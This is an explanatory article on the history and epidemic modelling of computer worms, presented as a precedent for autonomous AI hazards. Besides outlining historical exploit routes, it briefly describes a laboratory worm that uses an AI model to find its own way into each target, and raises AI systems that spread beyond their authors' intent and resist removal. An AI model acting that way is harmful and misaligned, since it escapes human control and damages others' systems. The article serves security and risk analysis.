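# Self-propagating malware as a precedent for autonomous AI hazards

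## What a computer worm is and how its spread is modelled

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. Worms have troubled the internet since the Morris worm of 1988. Some did little harm beyond clogging networks, while others destroyed data at companies around the world. Several spread well beyond the targets or limits their creators intended and stayed on neglected machines for years.

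Worms are the main historical case of software that acts without an operator, exceeds its authors' intent and resists removal. Researchers and governments now worry that AI systems might do the same, and worms provide several decades of evidence about what happened when real programs spread and people tried to remove them. One reason to doubt that this evidence is a good guide to AI is that past worms carried a fixed set of ways into other computers, which defenders could close. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that instead uses an AI model to work out its own way into each new target.

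### The vocabulary

Most worms get into a computer through a vulnerability, a flaw in its software or hardware. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to gain access, and a patch is a software update that fixes it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes two delays before a patch protects anyone. The vendor needs time to write and release it, and users take more time to install it. The second delay can be the more harmful one. WannaCry and NotPetya, two very destructive worms of 2017, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

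The payload is the part of a malicious program that does its intended work, such as encrypting files. A worm can do damage without a payload. Halstead and Righetti give the example of Melissa, which shut down networks in 1999 just through the traffic it generated as it spread.

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes worms from viruses. It describes a virus as inserting copies of itself into other programs or data files and often needing a user to open one of them, whereas a worm is self-contained and usually runs without a user's help. The distinction is loose because some worms also depend on users. Many early worms arrived as email attachments and could not spread further until someone opened them.

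Some worms leave the computers they infect under an operator's control. These computers together are called a botnet, and they receive orders and updates through a command channel. Operators typically use botnets, or rent them out, to send spam or flood websites with traffic.

Containment means stopping a worm's further spread or cutting off its operator's control, and it can succeed while every infected machine stays infected. Eradication means removing the worm from all of them. Souppaya and Scarfone warn against confusing the two, because malware on a disconnected machine may go on doing damage, and some malware wipes the disk when it loses outside contact. They also count fixing the weakness that let the malware in as part of eradication, since a cleaned machine with the same flaw can be infected again. Even after a thorough cleanup, malware can remain in a backup or on a removable drive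 and reappear years later when somebody restores the backup or connects the drive.

Malware also differs in who, if anyone, changes it after release. Fixed code is malware that no one alters once it is out, so a defence that works against it keeps working. Maintained code has human operators who update it in response to defenders. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) pointed out in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that a worm that accepts updates remains a significant threat even after defenders have removed most copies, because the few that survive can receive new code.

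### How an infection grows

The standard model of worm spread comes from epidemiology. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that carry the worm, and let β be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost none of them has the worm yet. As the infection grows, a share i of the machines it reaches already has the worm, so only 1−i of its attempts count. Multiplying the infected share by the rate of useful attempts gives

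di/dt = βi(1−i)

Early on, 1−i is close to 1 and the infected share grows exponentially, doubling every ln2/β hours. Later the worm runs short of new machines and the curve flattens. The exact solution, for a starting share i₀, is

i(t) = i₀e^(βt) / (1 − i₀ + i₀e^(βt))

If 100 of 1,000,000 vulnerable machines are infected at the start and β = 0.7 an hour, the number of infected machines at first doubles about every hour (0.693/0.7). Half the machines are infected after about 13 hours (ln(9,999)/0.7).

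| Hours since the start | Infected machines (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 99,000 |
| 13 | 472,000 |
| 16 | 880,000 |
| 20 | 992,000 |

The worm takes ten hours to reach a tenth of the machines and then about six more to reach nine tenths. Defenders could stop it most easily at the start, when hardly anyone has noticed it. Doubling time is convenient for comparing outbreaks, including WannaCry, because it depends only on β and not on how many machines are vulnerable or how many the author infected first.

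The value 0.7 comes from Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001. Staniford and colleagues fitted this equation to hourly counts of the worm's probes at a single site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Each copy probed random addresses, so the number of probes reaching any one site rose and fell with the number of infected machines. The fit gave a β of about 1.8 an hour on 19 July, a doubling time of some 23 minutes, and about 0.7 when the worm became active again on 1 August. The code was the same, so they attributed the drop to a smaller supply of targets, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between. This fast response lengthened the doubling time to an hour but did not stop the worm.

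The fit is good for such a crude model, and Staniford and colleagues acknowledge its simplifications. They assume that every infected machine attacks at the same rate whatever its hardware or connection, that it picks targets uniformly at random, and that nobody patches, cleans or switches off a machine while the worm spreads. They also ignore spread inside private networks behind firewalls. These simplifications are tolerable for the first day of a fast, randomly scanning worm but not over months, when the assumption that infected machines stay infected matters most.

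### Cleaning and patching

Suppose that owners clean infected machines at a rate γ, so that an infection lasts 1/γ hours on average, and that a cleaned machine is as vulnerable as before. The equation becomes

di/dt = βi(1−i) − γi

*Analysis of Contagion Dynamics with Active Cyber Defenders* (Paarporn and Xu, 2023) describes this model in terms of malware. If β is greater than γ, the infected share i settles at 1−γ/β, where new infections balance cleanings. Otherwise, the worm dies out.

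With β = 0.7 and an average of ten hours to clean a machine (γ = 0.1), infections in the example settle at about 86 per cent of machines, or 857,000. Cutting the average to two hours lowers this to 29 per cent, or 286,000. To make the worm die out, owners would have to clean each infected machine within about 86 minutes on average, and keep doing so. Few organisations could manage that, and a million separate owners would be even less likely to.

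The infected share also reaches the same level from any starting value above zero, as the exact solution in *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (2017) shows. A one-off clean-up therefore reduces infection only temporarily. If one cut the infected share in the example from 86 per cent to 1 per cent, and cleaning then returned to its old rate, the worm would regain half its former level in about seven hours.

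Patching works differently because a patched machine leaves the pool for good. A patch does not remove a worm that is already inside, so an infected machine also needs cleaning. If a worm picks targets at random, its attempts on patched machines fail, which lowers β in proportion to the share patched, as happened to Code Red. Patching half the machines in the example would cut β to 0.35, and the worm would settle at about 357,000 of the 500,000 still vulnerable. It would die out once owners had patched about 86 per cent of the original million. The share that must be patched depends on how fast people clean the rest.

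An average γ hides the machines that are hardest to clean up. A company's laptops may have a high γ while a forgotten server has a γ of nearly zero, and a worm can survive on forgotten servers however high the laptops' γ is.

Paarporn and Xu extend the model to a population in which a share x of machines are active defenders that clean infected machines they come into contact with at a rate β′. The worm then dies out if β is no greater than γ + β′x. In the running example, with γ = 0.1, β′x would have to reach 0.6 an hour. If half of all machines were active defenders, each would have to clean at 1.2 an hour, which is higher than the worm's infection rate. The difficulty is that active defenders have to run code on other people's computers.

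These models assume that every machine is equally likely to infect every other. In real networks, a few machines or people have far more connections than the rest. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) that the epidemic threshold disappears on very large networks of this kind. The highly connected hubs catch an infection easily and pass it on to so many others that even a weakly contagious program persists, though only on a very small fraction of machines.

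Prevalence reports from 1996 to 2000 covering 814 viruses showed that strains which survived their first two months had a characteristic lifetime of six to fourteen months, although antivirus software usually arrived within days or weeks of the first report. This suggests that persistence depended on how widely people adopted protection and much less on how soon a cure existed. These were mostly viruses passed along by email or shared files, so the network argument fits email worms better than worms that probe random addresses, but the point about adoption applies to both.

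### The limits of detection

Cleaning infected machines requires knowing which ones are infected. Fred Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can detect every possible virus (a program that infects other programs) without error.

The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists, one that can always tell whether a program is a virus. A program could then run the detector on itself and contradict the answer, by infecting other programs if the answer is "not a virus" and doing nothing if the answer is "virus". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Evans reaches the same conclusion another way in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A perfect virus detector could be turned into a program that decides whether any other program will ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

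The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right about nearly all of them. Any detector that always gives an answer will sometimes miss a virus or flag a harmless program, and antivirus companies balance the two errors according to what their customers will tolerate. Cohen stressed that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme. The theorem does not prevent defenders from searching for a worm with fixed code once they have a copy. The worms that lasted did not need to be undetectable, because many owners never checked their computers for them.

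Cohen's more worrying observation is that an attacker who knows a particular detection scheme can write a virus that evades it. He also proved that no general procedure can decide whether two differing versions of a self-altering virus are equivalent. Neither result matters much to defenders when the code does not change, but both matter more against maintained code, which its operators can change whenever a scanner starts detecting it. They would also matter more against adaptive worms if those come to vary their code as well as their attacks.

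Monitoring what a program does partly avoids the limits of inspecting its code. Cohen doubted this approach because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software, and he argued that sorting programs perfectly by behaviour is also undecidable. Evans is more hopeful about tools that monitor a program as it runs and block harmful actions, and sees no theoretical reason why they could not be perfect. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can block an action without classifying the whole program. It is still hard to define precisely which actions are harmful, because the same operation may be an attack in one program and a routine update in another.

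## The Morris worm of 1988

The earliest known worm was an experiment called Creeper. Bob Thomas of the research firm BBN wrote it in 1971 to move between mainframes on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then made a version that copied itself instead of moving. Another program, Reaper, found and deleted the copies.

At the end of the 1970s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built programs that spread across idle machines on the office network and divided large computations among them. They took the name "worm" from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how they left a small worm running overnight and found crashed machines all over the building the next morning. When a machine was restarted, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a network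 message that made every copy quit, and they used it to stop the worm, which had crashed about 100 machines.

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It had no stop command and ran on other people's computers. At the time, the internet linked about 60,000 machines, most of them at universities, laboratories and government sites. Researchers named Morris II, a 2024 AI worm, after Morris's worm.

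### Four ways in

The worm could infect only VAX and Sun-3 computers running a version of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), an analysis written at Purdue University within weeks of the outbreak, describes how the worm got into them.

The worm spread partly through sendmail, the program that delivered email on most of these machines. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a remote sender supply commands in place of a recipient's address, and many vendors and administrators left it switched on. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, mentions that several people had reported the unsafe default to Berkeley during an earlier release, but the next release still had it.

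The worm also spread through finger, a service that answered queries about a machine's users. Finger read incoming text without checking its length, so an overlong message could overwrite part of the computer's memory and make the computer run the sender's instructions. Morris wrote this attack only for VAX computers.

The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept scrambled passwords in a file that any user could read, so a program could scramble its own guesses and look for matches without triggering an alarm. The worm tried the account name, the user's names, a list of 432 words and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that it had broken more than half their passwords. It then tried each broken password on other machines where the same person had an account.

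The last route was a convenience feature of Unix. Users could list "trusted" machines from which they could log in without a password, and the worm used this trust to move between machines without exploiting any flaw.

Whichever route it took, the worm first sent over a short starter program. The target machine compiled this program (turned it into runnable code), and the program then fetched the rest of the worm. The worm almost never gained administrator rights and destroyed no data, but it caused damage through the number of its copies.

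### The one-in-seven rule

Morris did not want copies to pile up on a machine, since that would slow it down and reveal the worm. Each new copy was therefore supposed to check for another copy already running on the machine. If it found one, a random choice determined which of the two would quit.

The obvious defense was a decoy, a harmless program that answered new copies as if it were the worm and made them quit. To get around this, Morris had one copy in seven skip the check for an existing copy and run indefinitely. Spafford calls these copies "immortal".

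The harm this rule did depended on how often a machine was reinfected, and Morris guessed far too low. He expected a restart every week or two to clear out any extra copies. With one reinfection a day and a restart every week, a machine would pick up about one immortal copy between restarts, which nobody would notice. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes a physics department machine in Chicago that logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7.30 am, or about 30 an hour. If every attempt at that rate succeeded, one in seven would add an immortal copy, for a total of more than four an hour. In the simple epidemic model, such repeat attempts have no effect.

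The check had other faults. A copy that had lost the draw went on guessing passwords for some time before quitting. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, all but one could fail to register, which made them immune to later checks. The check often timed out on slow machines, so it worked less well as a computer became more overloaded. The worm took its targets largely from each machine's own lists of neighbours rather than from random addresses, so copies on a local network kept attacking the same computers.

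A gateway machine at the University of Utah had about 100 processes waiting to run, when it would normally have had fewer than ten at night. Princeton's main computer crashed with 68 waiting. Eichin and Rochlis think this overload also defeated the worm, because it drew people's attention. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, computer experts believed that a slightly improved version could have altered files for weeks without being detected.

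### What Morris intended and what the court found

*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on Morris's appeal of his conviction, describes his goal as showing how poor network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and be hard to detect or kill. He released it from a machine at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

Spafford, writing before the trial, objected to people who claimed to know Morris's motive from the program's behaviour. He found no instructions to damage anything and no mechanism to halt the spread, and he thought an accidental release unlikely. Both findings fit the court's account that Morris meant the worm to spread widely without doing harm.

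The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation if doing so prevented their authorised use and caused losses of $1,000 or more. Nobody had tested it on a worm. GAO had noted that the act did not define "access", and had doubted whether slowing a machine down would count as preventing its use. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris, making him the first person convicted of a felony under the act. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

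On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The 1984 version of the law had put a requirement of knowledge before both the access and the damage. The 1986 version stated the requirement only once, before the access, so the judges concluded that it did not extend to the damage. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court replied that he had not used sendmail or finger for anything like their intended purpose, and that the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. Under this ruling, someone who deliberately sends a program into other people's computers can be guilty even if the damage is an accident.

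### Two days in November

Spafford compiled a chronology from emails and postings, with all times in US Eastern. The worm was running at Cornell by about 5 pm on Wednesday 2 November. Stanford discovered it at 9 pm, and soon after 10 pm two programmers at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on a gateway machine. By 11.40 pm researchers there had identified sendmail and the trusted-machine feature as routes in and were shutting off other network services. The MIT Media Lab disconnected from the campus network at about the same time. At 2.38 am on Thursday Peter Yee posted a message beginning "We are under attack" to a network engineers' mailing list.

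Morris saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he expected and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3.34 am Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. It was the most useful message of the night, but almost nobody received it in time. One of the steps closed the finger flaw, which, as far as Eichin and Rochlis could tell, nobody else had yet identified. The University of Rochester sent out a description of that attack about 16 hours later.

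The court blamed the delay of Sudduth's message on a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis trace it to a mail relay that was down for most of the crisis, one of several major forwarding machines whose mail programs had stopped running as sites cut off email to keep the worm out. They put the delay at 20 hours, plus another 6 before the message reached MIT. The mail headers they reproduce suggest a longer delay, because the headers show the message arriving at 5.59 am on Saturday, some 50 hours after Sudduth sent it.

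Just before 6 am on Thursday, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail, which closed only one of the worm's routes in. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler, which stopped the worm whichever route it used, because it could no longer build itself on the target. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found the worm back on machines they had already patched. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the sendmail patch was not enough, but had not publicised this.

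Other sites shut down their machines, including more than 120 at SRI, a research institute in California. Between a third and a half of those turned out to be infected. At 11.30 am the Defense Communications Agency cut the links between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, and restored them the next day.

Fully disconnecting a site kept the worm out, but turning off only email did not, because the worm had other routes. Turning off email also cut the site off from the people working on a cure. Spafford forwarded Bostic's warning at 8.18 am, and it reached the University of Maryland at 9 pm. A Berkeley researcher had worked out the finger attack by about 8 am, but his colleagues did not read his email for more than 12 hours. Bostic's patches for both flaws went out at 7.19 pm and arrived corrupted, so many sites had to wait until Friday. MIT and Berkeley never cut their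 outside connections, and Eichin and Rochlis credit this for the two universities' ability to work together.

The MIT and Berkeley groups spent Thursday night decompiling the worm, turning its machine code back into readable source code, to find out whether it had damaged anything or left behind a "time bomb" that would go off later. The MIT team also ran a copy on a test network behind a bridge and recorded its traffic. MIT finished at about 5 am on Friday and Berkeley at about 9 am, and neither found anything destructive.

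Bostic posted the final patches late on Friday afternoon. By that evening, two days after the worm's release, most sites had removed it, and most machines were back online by the following Tuesday. However, network monitors recorded infection attempts from surviving copies until early December, and some sites had not reconnected after three weeks because they doubted their systems were secure.

### Where the 6,000 came from

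Most accounts of the Morris worm put the number of infected machines at about 6,000. The figure goes back to Thursday evening, when two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 per cent "a pure guess". Journalists applied that percentage to the whole internet, and some then reported that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000 machines.

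GAO found no official count of infected machines, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It also noted that other sites may not have had the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

A survey is better evidence than an extrapolated guess, but the low end looks doubtful. Someone at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If so, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections. A few thousand is a reasonable estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

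### Why removal worked

The worm ran in memory and deleted its files from the disk, so restarting a machine removed it, but neighbouring machines soon infected the computer again. MIT's Statistics Center tried for some time to get rid of the worm and kept failing for this reason. Administrators had to restart their machines and also close the routes the worm used to get in.

They could do so within days because nobody was changing the program. The worm had no working command channel. Morris had included a routine meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley now and then, perhaps to count infections or to cast suspicion on people there, but he wrote it incorrectly and it sent nothing. The starter program had room for 20 files and used only three, which led to speculation that he had planned a more elaborate version. None followed, so Friday's patches were still effective in December.

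The defenders worried that somebody else might modify the worm. MIT and Berkeley kept their decompiled source code private, since adding a destructive line or two would have been easy. Spafford expected this to help only briefly, and by 8 December he knew of at least eleven decompiled versions.

The network was also small enough for administrators to coordinate through personal contacts. Spafford sent his first warning to a few mailing lists and about 30 administrators, who became the core of a list that grew to more than 300 people. Experts who met on 8 November to review the incident attributed the quick recovery almost entirely to this "old-boy" network of Unix specialists. Many of the specialists also had the source code of their systems and could write fixes without waiting for a vendor.

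Administrators outside this circle fared worse, and many learned of the worm from newspapers or television. At research sites, the administrators were often scientists who did the job part-time, and some could not tell which of several conflicting fixes to trust. More than a month after the outbreak, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and finger.

### The first emergency response team

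The 8 November meeting recommended a permanent centre to coordinate responses to future incidents. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. GAO dates CERT's founding to mid-November, but Spafford says DARPA acted only after an intruder broke into a Milnet machine on 29 November and the authorities again cut the links to the Arpanet.

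CERT began with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate the response to emergencies, handle information about flaws and fixes, and promote better security among users. In effect, it turned the old-boy network into a permanent organisation. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre in February 1989, and two federal bodies prepared alternative communication systems in case an attack disabled email.

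GAO describes CERT's mandate as supporting all the internet's research users, while Spafford understood it to cover only the Arpanet and Milnet and feared that separate teams for other networks would become rivals. GAO wanted the government to create a single body to set security policy for the whole internet, including policy on patches. CERT could recommend that a site install a patch but had no authority to require it.

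## The fast worms of 2001 to 2005

Administrators worked out a cure for the Morris worm, told each other about it and got rid of the worm in about two days. For more than a decade afterwards, worms that broke into machines without a user's help caused only small outbreaks. In July 2001, Code Red infected 359,000 computers in a day, and in January 2003, Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

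### Code Red

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Every copy generated the same supposedly random list of addresses, so new copies mostly probed machines that earlier copies had already tried. A version without the mistake began to spread on 19 July.

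In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the Code-Red worm mainly by monitoring a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of the internet. Machines had little reason to contact these addresses, so the sudden influx of probes revealed which ones were infected. They counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to spread only during the first 19 days of each month and to flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th.

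Restarting a machine removed Code Red, as it had removed the Morris worm. On 19 July, however, so many copies were circulating that many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. According to Staniford and colleagues, machines with wrong clocks kept the worm going after the cut-off. It began spreading rapidly again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight.

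The weeks between the two outbreaks tested how people respond to a known threat. Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 of the originally infected machines, chosen at random, to see whether their owners had patched them. The press had covered the worm heavily and predicted its return, yet the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 per cent a day. The patched share was 32 per cent when the worm came back and rose to 64 per cent only afterwards. Staniford and colleagues' estimate of slightly more than half was higher than 32 per cent, perhaps because some owners had switched off or shielded their servers without patching them, which would have slowed the worm just as much.

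Many owners of infected machines probably didn't know they were running a web server. The number of infected machines rose at about 8 am local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers that people switched off when they went home. By 14 August owners had patched 66 per cent of the infected machines in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States, but only 20 per cent in South Korea and 13 per cent in China.

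Counting infected machines over a longer period was hard because internet providers often give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one infected machine can look like many. Two million addresses sent out Code Red between 2 and 16 August, but no more than 143,000 did so in any ten minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that counting addresses is a poor way to measure a worm's size over more than 24 hours.

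From 4 August, an unrelated worm called Code Red II exploited the same flaw as Code Red and installed a backdoor that gave outsiders full control of the machine. It shut itself down on 1 October, as programmed. Nimda, which appeared on 18 September, had at least five ways to spread, including through the backdoors Code Red II had left. Nimda stayed on the internet for months, and the original Code Red kept returning every month.

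### Slammer and the forecast of faster worms

Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that Code Red was slow compared with what a skilled author could achieve. In their simulation, an improved worm infected most of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's line about everyone being famous for 15 minutes. They also calculated that a "flash worm" could infect almost every vulnerable server in under 30 seconds. Because no person could respond that fast, they proposed a national or international malware centre modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control.

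Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that a researcher had found the previous July and Microsoft had patched before the details became public. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which is a minimum because errors in the worm's random number generator hid some infected machines from their monitors.

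| | Code Red (19 July 2001) | Slammer (25 January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | more than 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Probes per second from each infected machine | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time to reach most vulnerable machines | under 14 hours | about 10 minutes |
| Patch available beforehand | 23 days | about six months |

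Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it was small enough to fit in a single message that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red had to wait for each machine it contacted to answer. After about three minutes, the machines infected with Slammer were together sending more than 55 million probes a second. Growth then slowed because the worm had used up much of the network's capacity.

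The doubling times come from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). They don't quite match the epidemic model's formula, ln2/β, and seem to be the average time one infected machine took to infect another. Slammer's initial rate was 7 infections a minute, or one about every 8.5 seconds, and the fitted rate for Code Red was 1.6 an hour, or one about every 37 minutes. The infected population doubles sooner because new copies start infecting others immediately. The formula gives doubling times of about 6 seconds for Slammer and 26 minutes for Code Red. The Code Red figure is close to the 23 minutes implied by the fit of Staniford and colleagues. On either measure, Slammer was about 260 times as fast as Code Red.

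Slammer beat the 15-minute forecast of 2002, and the columnist Scott Bradner (2003) thought it had shown that even those forecasters were too conservative. But it was still some 20 times slower than their flash worm, and no worm in this period came close to the flash worm's speed.

Slammer carried no payload, but its traffic cut many sites off from the internet. It disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and caused airlines to cancel flights. Many sites began blocking the worm within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

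The defenders were also lucky in two ways. Slammer used a network port (a numbered channel for a type of traffic) that few important services needed, so sites could block it without much harm. Blocking a port that carried web pages might have done more damage than the worm. Slammer also kept probing noisily after it had run out of targets. Moore and colleagues think that if it had stopped probing after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

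### How fast a defence would have to be

Shortly before Slammer, some of the same researchers had studied what it would take to stop a worm by filtering network traffic. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one. It defined a defence as completely effective if at most 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. This had to hold in 95 per cent of simulated outbreaks, because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines early can spread much further than average. With no defence, the worm infected an average of 55 per cent of the machines within four hours, but up to 80 per cent in some runs.

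One way to filter is to block all traffic from any machine that shows signs of infection. Even if every network took part, this worked only when the system detected and blocked a machine within 20 minutes, because a machine left unblocked for longer had typically infected another. Content filtering, which blocks any message containing the worm's code, allowed two hours, because one sample of the code is enough to stop every identical copy. If each copy looked different, defenders would need a new sample for each infected machine, and content filtering would be no better than blocking machines.

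Faster worms leave defenders much less time to respond. In simulations of a worm that sent 100 probes a second, defenders had to block infected machines within 3 minutes or filter by content within 18 minutes to hold infections to 10 per cent. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second but had only about 75,000 vulnerable machines to hit, compared with 360,000 in the simulations, so its speed corresponds to about 830 probes a second in the simulated population (4,000 × 75,000/360,000). Defenders would therefore have had to start content filtering across the internet in a little over two minutes. Many sites took up to an hour.

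Containment also depends heavily on which networks take part. With a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75 per cent of customer networks filtered their own traffic. Filtering at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5 per cent, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted, because the worm kept spreading over the 0.3 per cent of routes that bypassed them.

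People could not meet these deadlines. Moore and colleagues note that during Code Red most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and that writing and testing a patch takes days even in a hurry. They concluded that a defence would have to detect a worm and start filtering automatically, and the Slammer analyses support the same conclusion. However, an automatic filter can block legitimate traffic by mistake, and nobody would have time to check it first. Moore and colleagues thought such mistakes unlikely if the filter's description of the worm was well chosen, but they called the overall task daunting because providers would also have to cooperate closely.

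### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

Another way to match a worm's speed is to release a second worm against it. After Code Red II, some people wrote countermeasures that entered infected machines through the worm's backdoor. In August 2003 somebody tried the idea on a much larger scale.

Blaster entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July 2003. CERT/CC (2003), the emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon, was reporting widespread Blaster activity by mid-August. A week after Blaster appeared, a worm called Welchia or Nachi began to enter computers through the same flaw. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Welchia deleted any copy of Blaster it found, installed Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and then looked for other computers to infect. Welchia was programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004, according to Smarter MSP, a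 trade blog.

Welchia was meant to help, installed a real patch and had an expiry date, but several organisations still suffered more from it than from Blaster because of the traffic it generated while searching for machines to fix. Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand. In Kentucky the worm disrupted state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support.

The US Navy's network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm. The software did not recognise Welchia, which arrived on Monday 18 August, and no update was available until that evening. The Navy had spent a month testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and was about to install it. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services for 50,000 computers nearly stopped, and that the Navy had contained the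 worm by Wednesday morning. The network had about 97,000 users at the time, so 50,000 computers would be around half of it. Weaver (2003), one of the forecasters of the Warhol worm, passed on a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. The Navy told IT World Canada that the worm had affected only the unclassified part and that earlier statements about the network being offline were wrong.

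Weaver wrote that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That seems right, because Welchia's author could not know what a given network could bear and had no way to stop the worm when networks began to fail. Welchia also installed the patch improperly, according to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*, so owners could not rely on the repair. An executive at the antivirus company Symantec said that the extra traffic was making it harder for administrators to clean up Blaster. The epidemic model with active defenders leaves out this harm, which is also relevant to proposals to use one AI against another.

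Welchia showed how slowly organisations patched their machines. In mid-July, the US Department of Veterans Affairs ordered its staff to install the patch, but many systems still lacked it a month later. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) quotes the department's security chief calling its patch management "horrendous". Even the Internal Revenue Service, which had automated tools for testing and installing patches, had not finished patching when Welchia struck.

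### Why major worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen happened before 2005, and the only later ones are Storm (2007), Conficker (2008), and WannaCry and NotPetya (both 2017). They believe individual hackers with modest skills wrote most of the early worms. They are confident of this for three of the 13 (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser) and tentative about five more, including Slammer. They attribute one to an experienced group and list who wrote the other four, including Code Red, as unknown.

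The list, which comes from Johansmeyer's *Perception Shapes Reality* (2024), a paper on cyber insurance, has serious weaknesses. It includes a worm if it affected a "significant" number of companies, a term the dataset does not define precisely, and if a public source put the damage above $800 million. Many of those sources are news sites, company blogs and consultancies that may have had reasons to exaggerate and don't explain their methods. The dataset gives damage of $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom. Halstead and Righetti consider these figures far too high, and Johansmeyer is sceptical of them too. Mimail is also doubtful because it infected only about 21,000 systems, so damage of $800 million would mean about $38,000 per system.

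Halstead and Righetti still think the decline is real. They know of no reason why the exaggeration should have changed over time, so they expect the trend to hold even if the amounts are wrong. That argument is weak on its own, since a few more years of inflated estimates at the start would produce the same pattern. Infection counts are better evidence, and they show that many early worms reached hundreds of thousands or millions of machines. The other reason to believe in the decline is that software companies made several changes that should have caused it.

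The best documented change is in patching. Microsoft began releasing security updates on a fixed monthly schedule in 2003, and its *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) traces the policy to a security memo Bill Gates sent in 2002. Halstead and Righetti describe the schedule as an explicit response to worms. A predictable date helps organisations such as the Navy plan their testing, but it does not protect people who never install updates.

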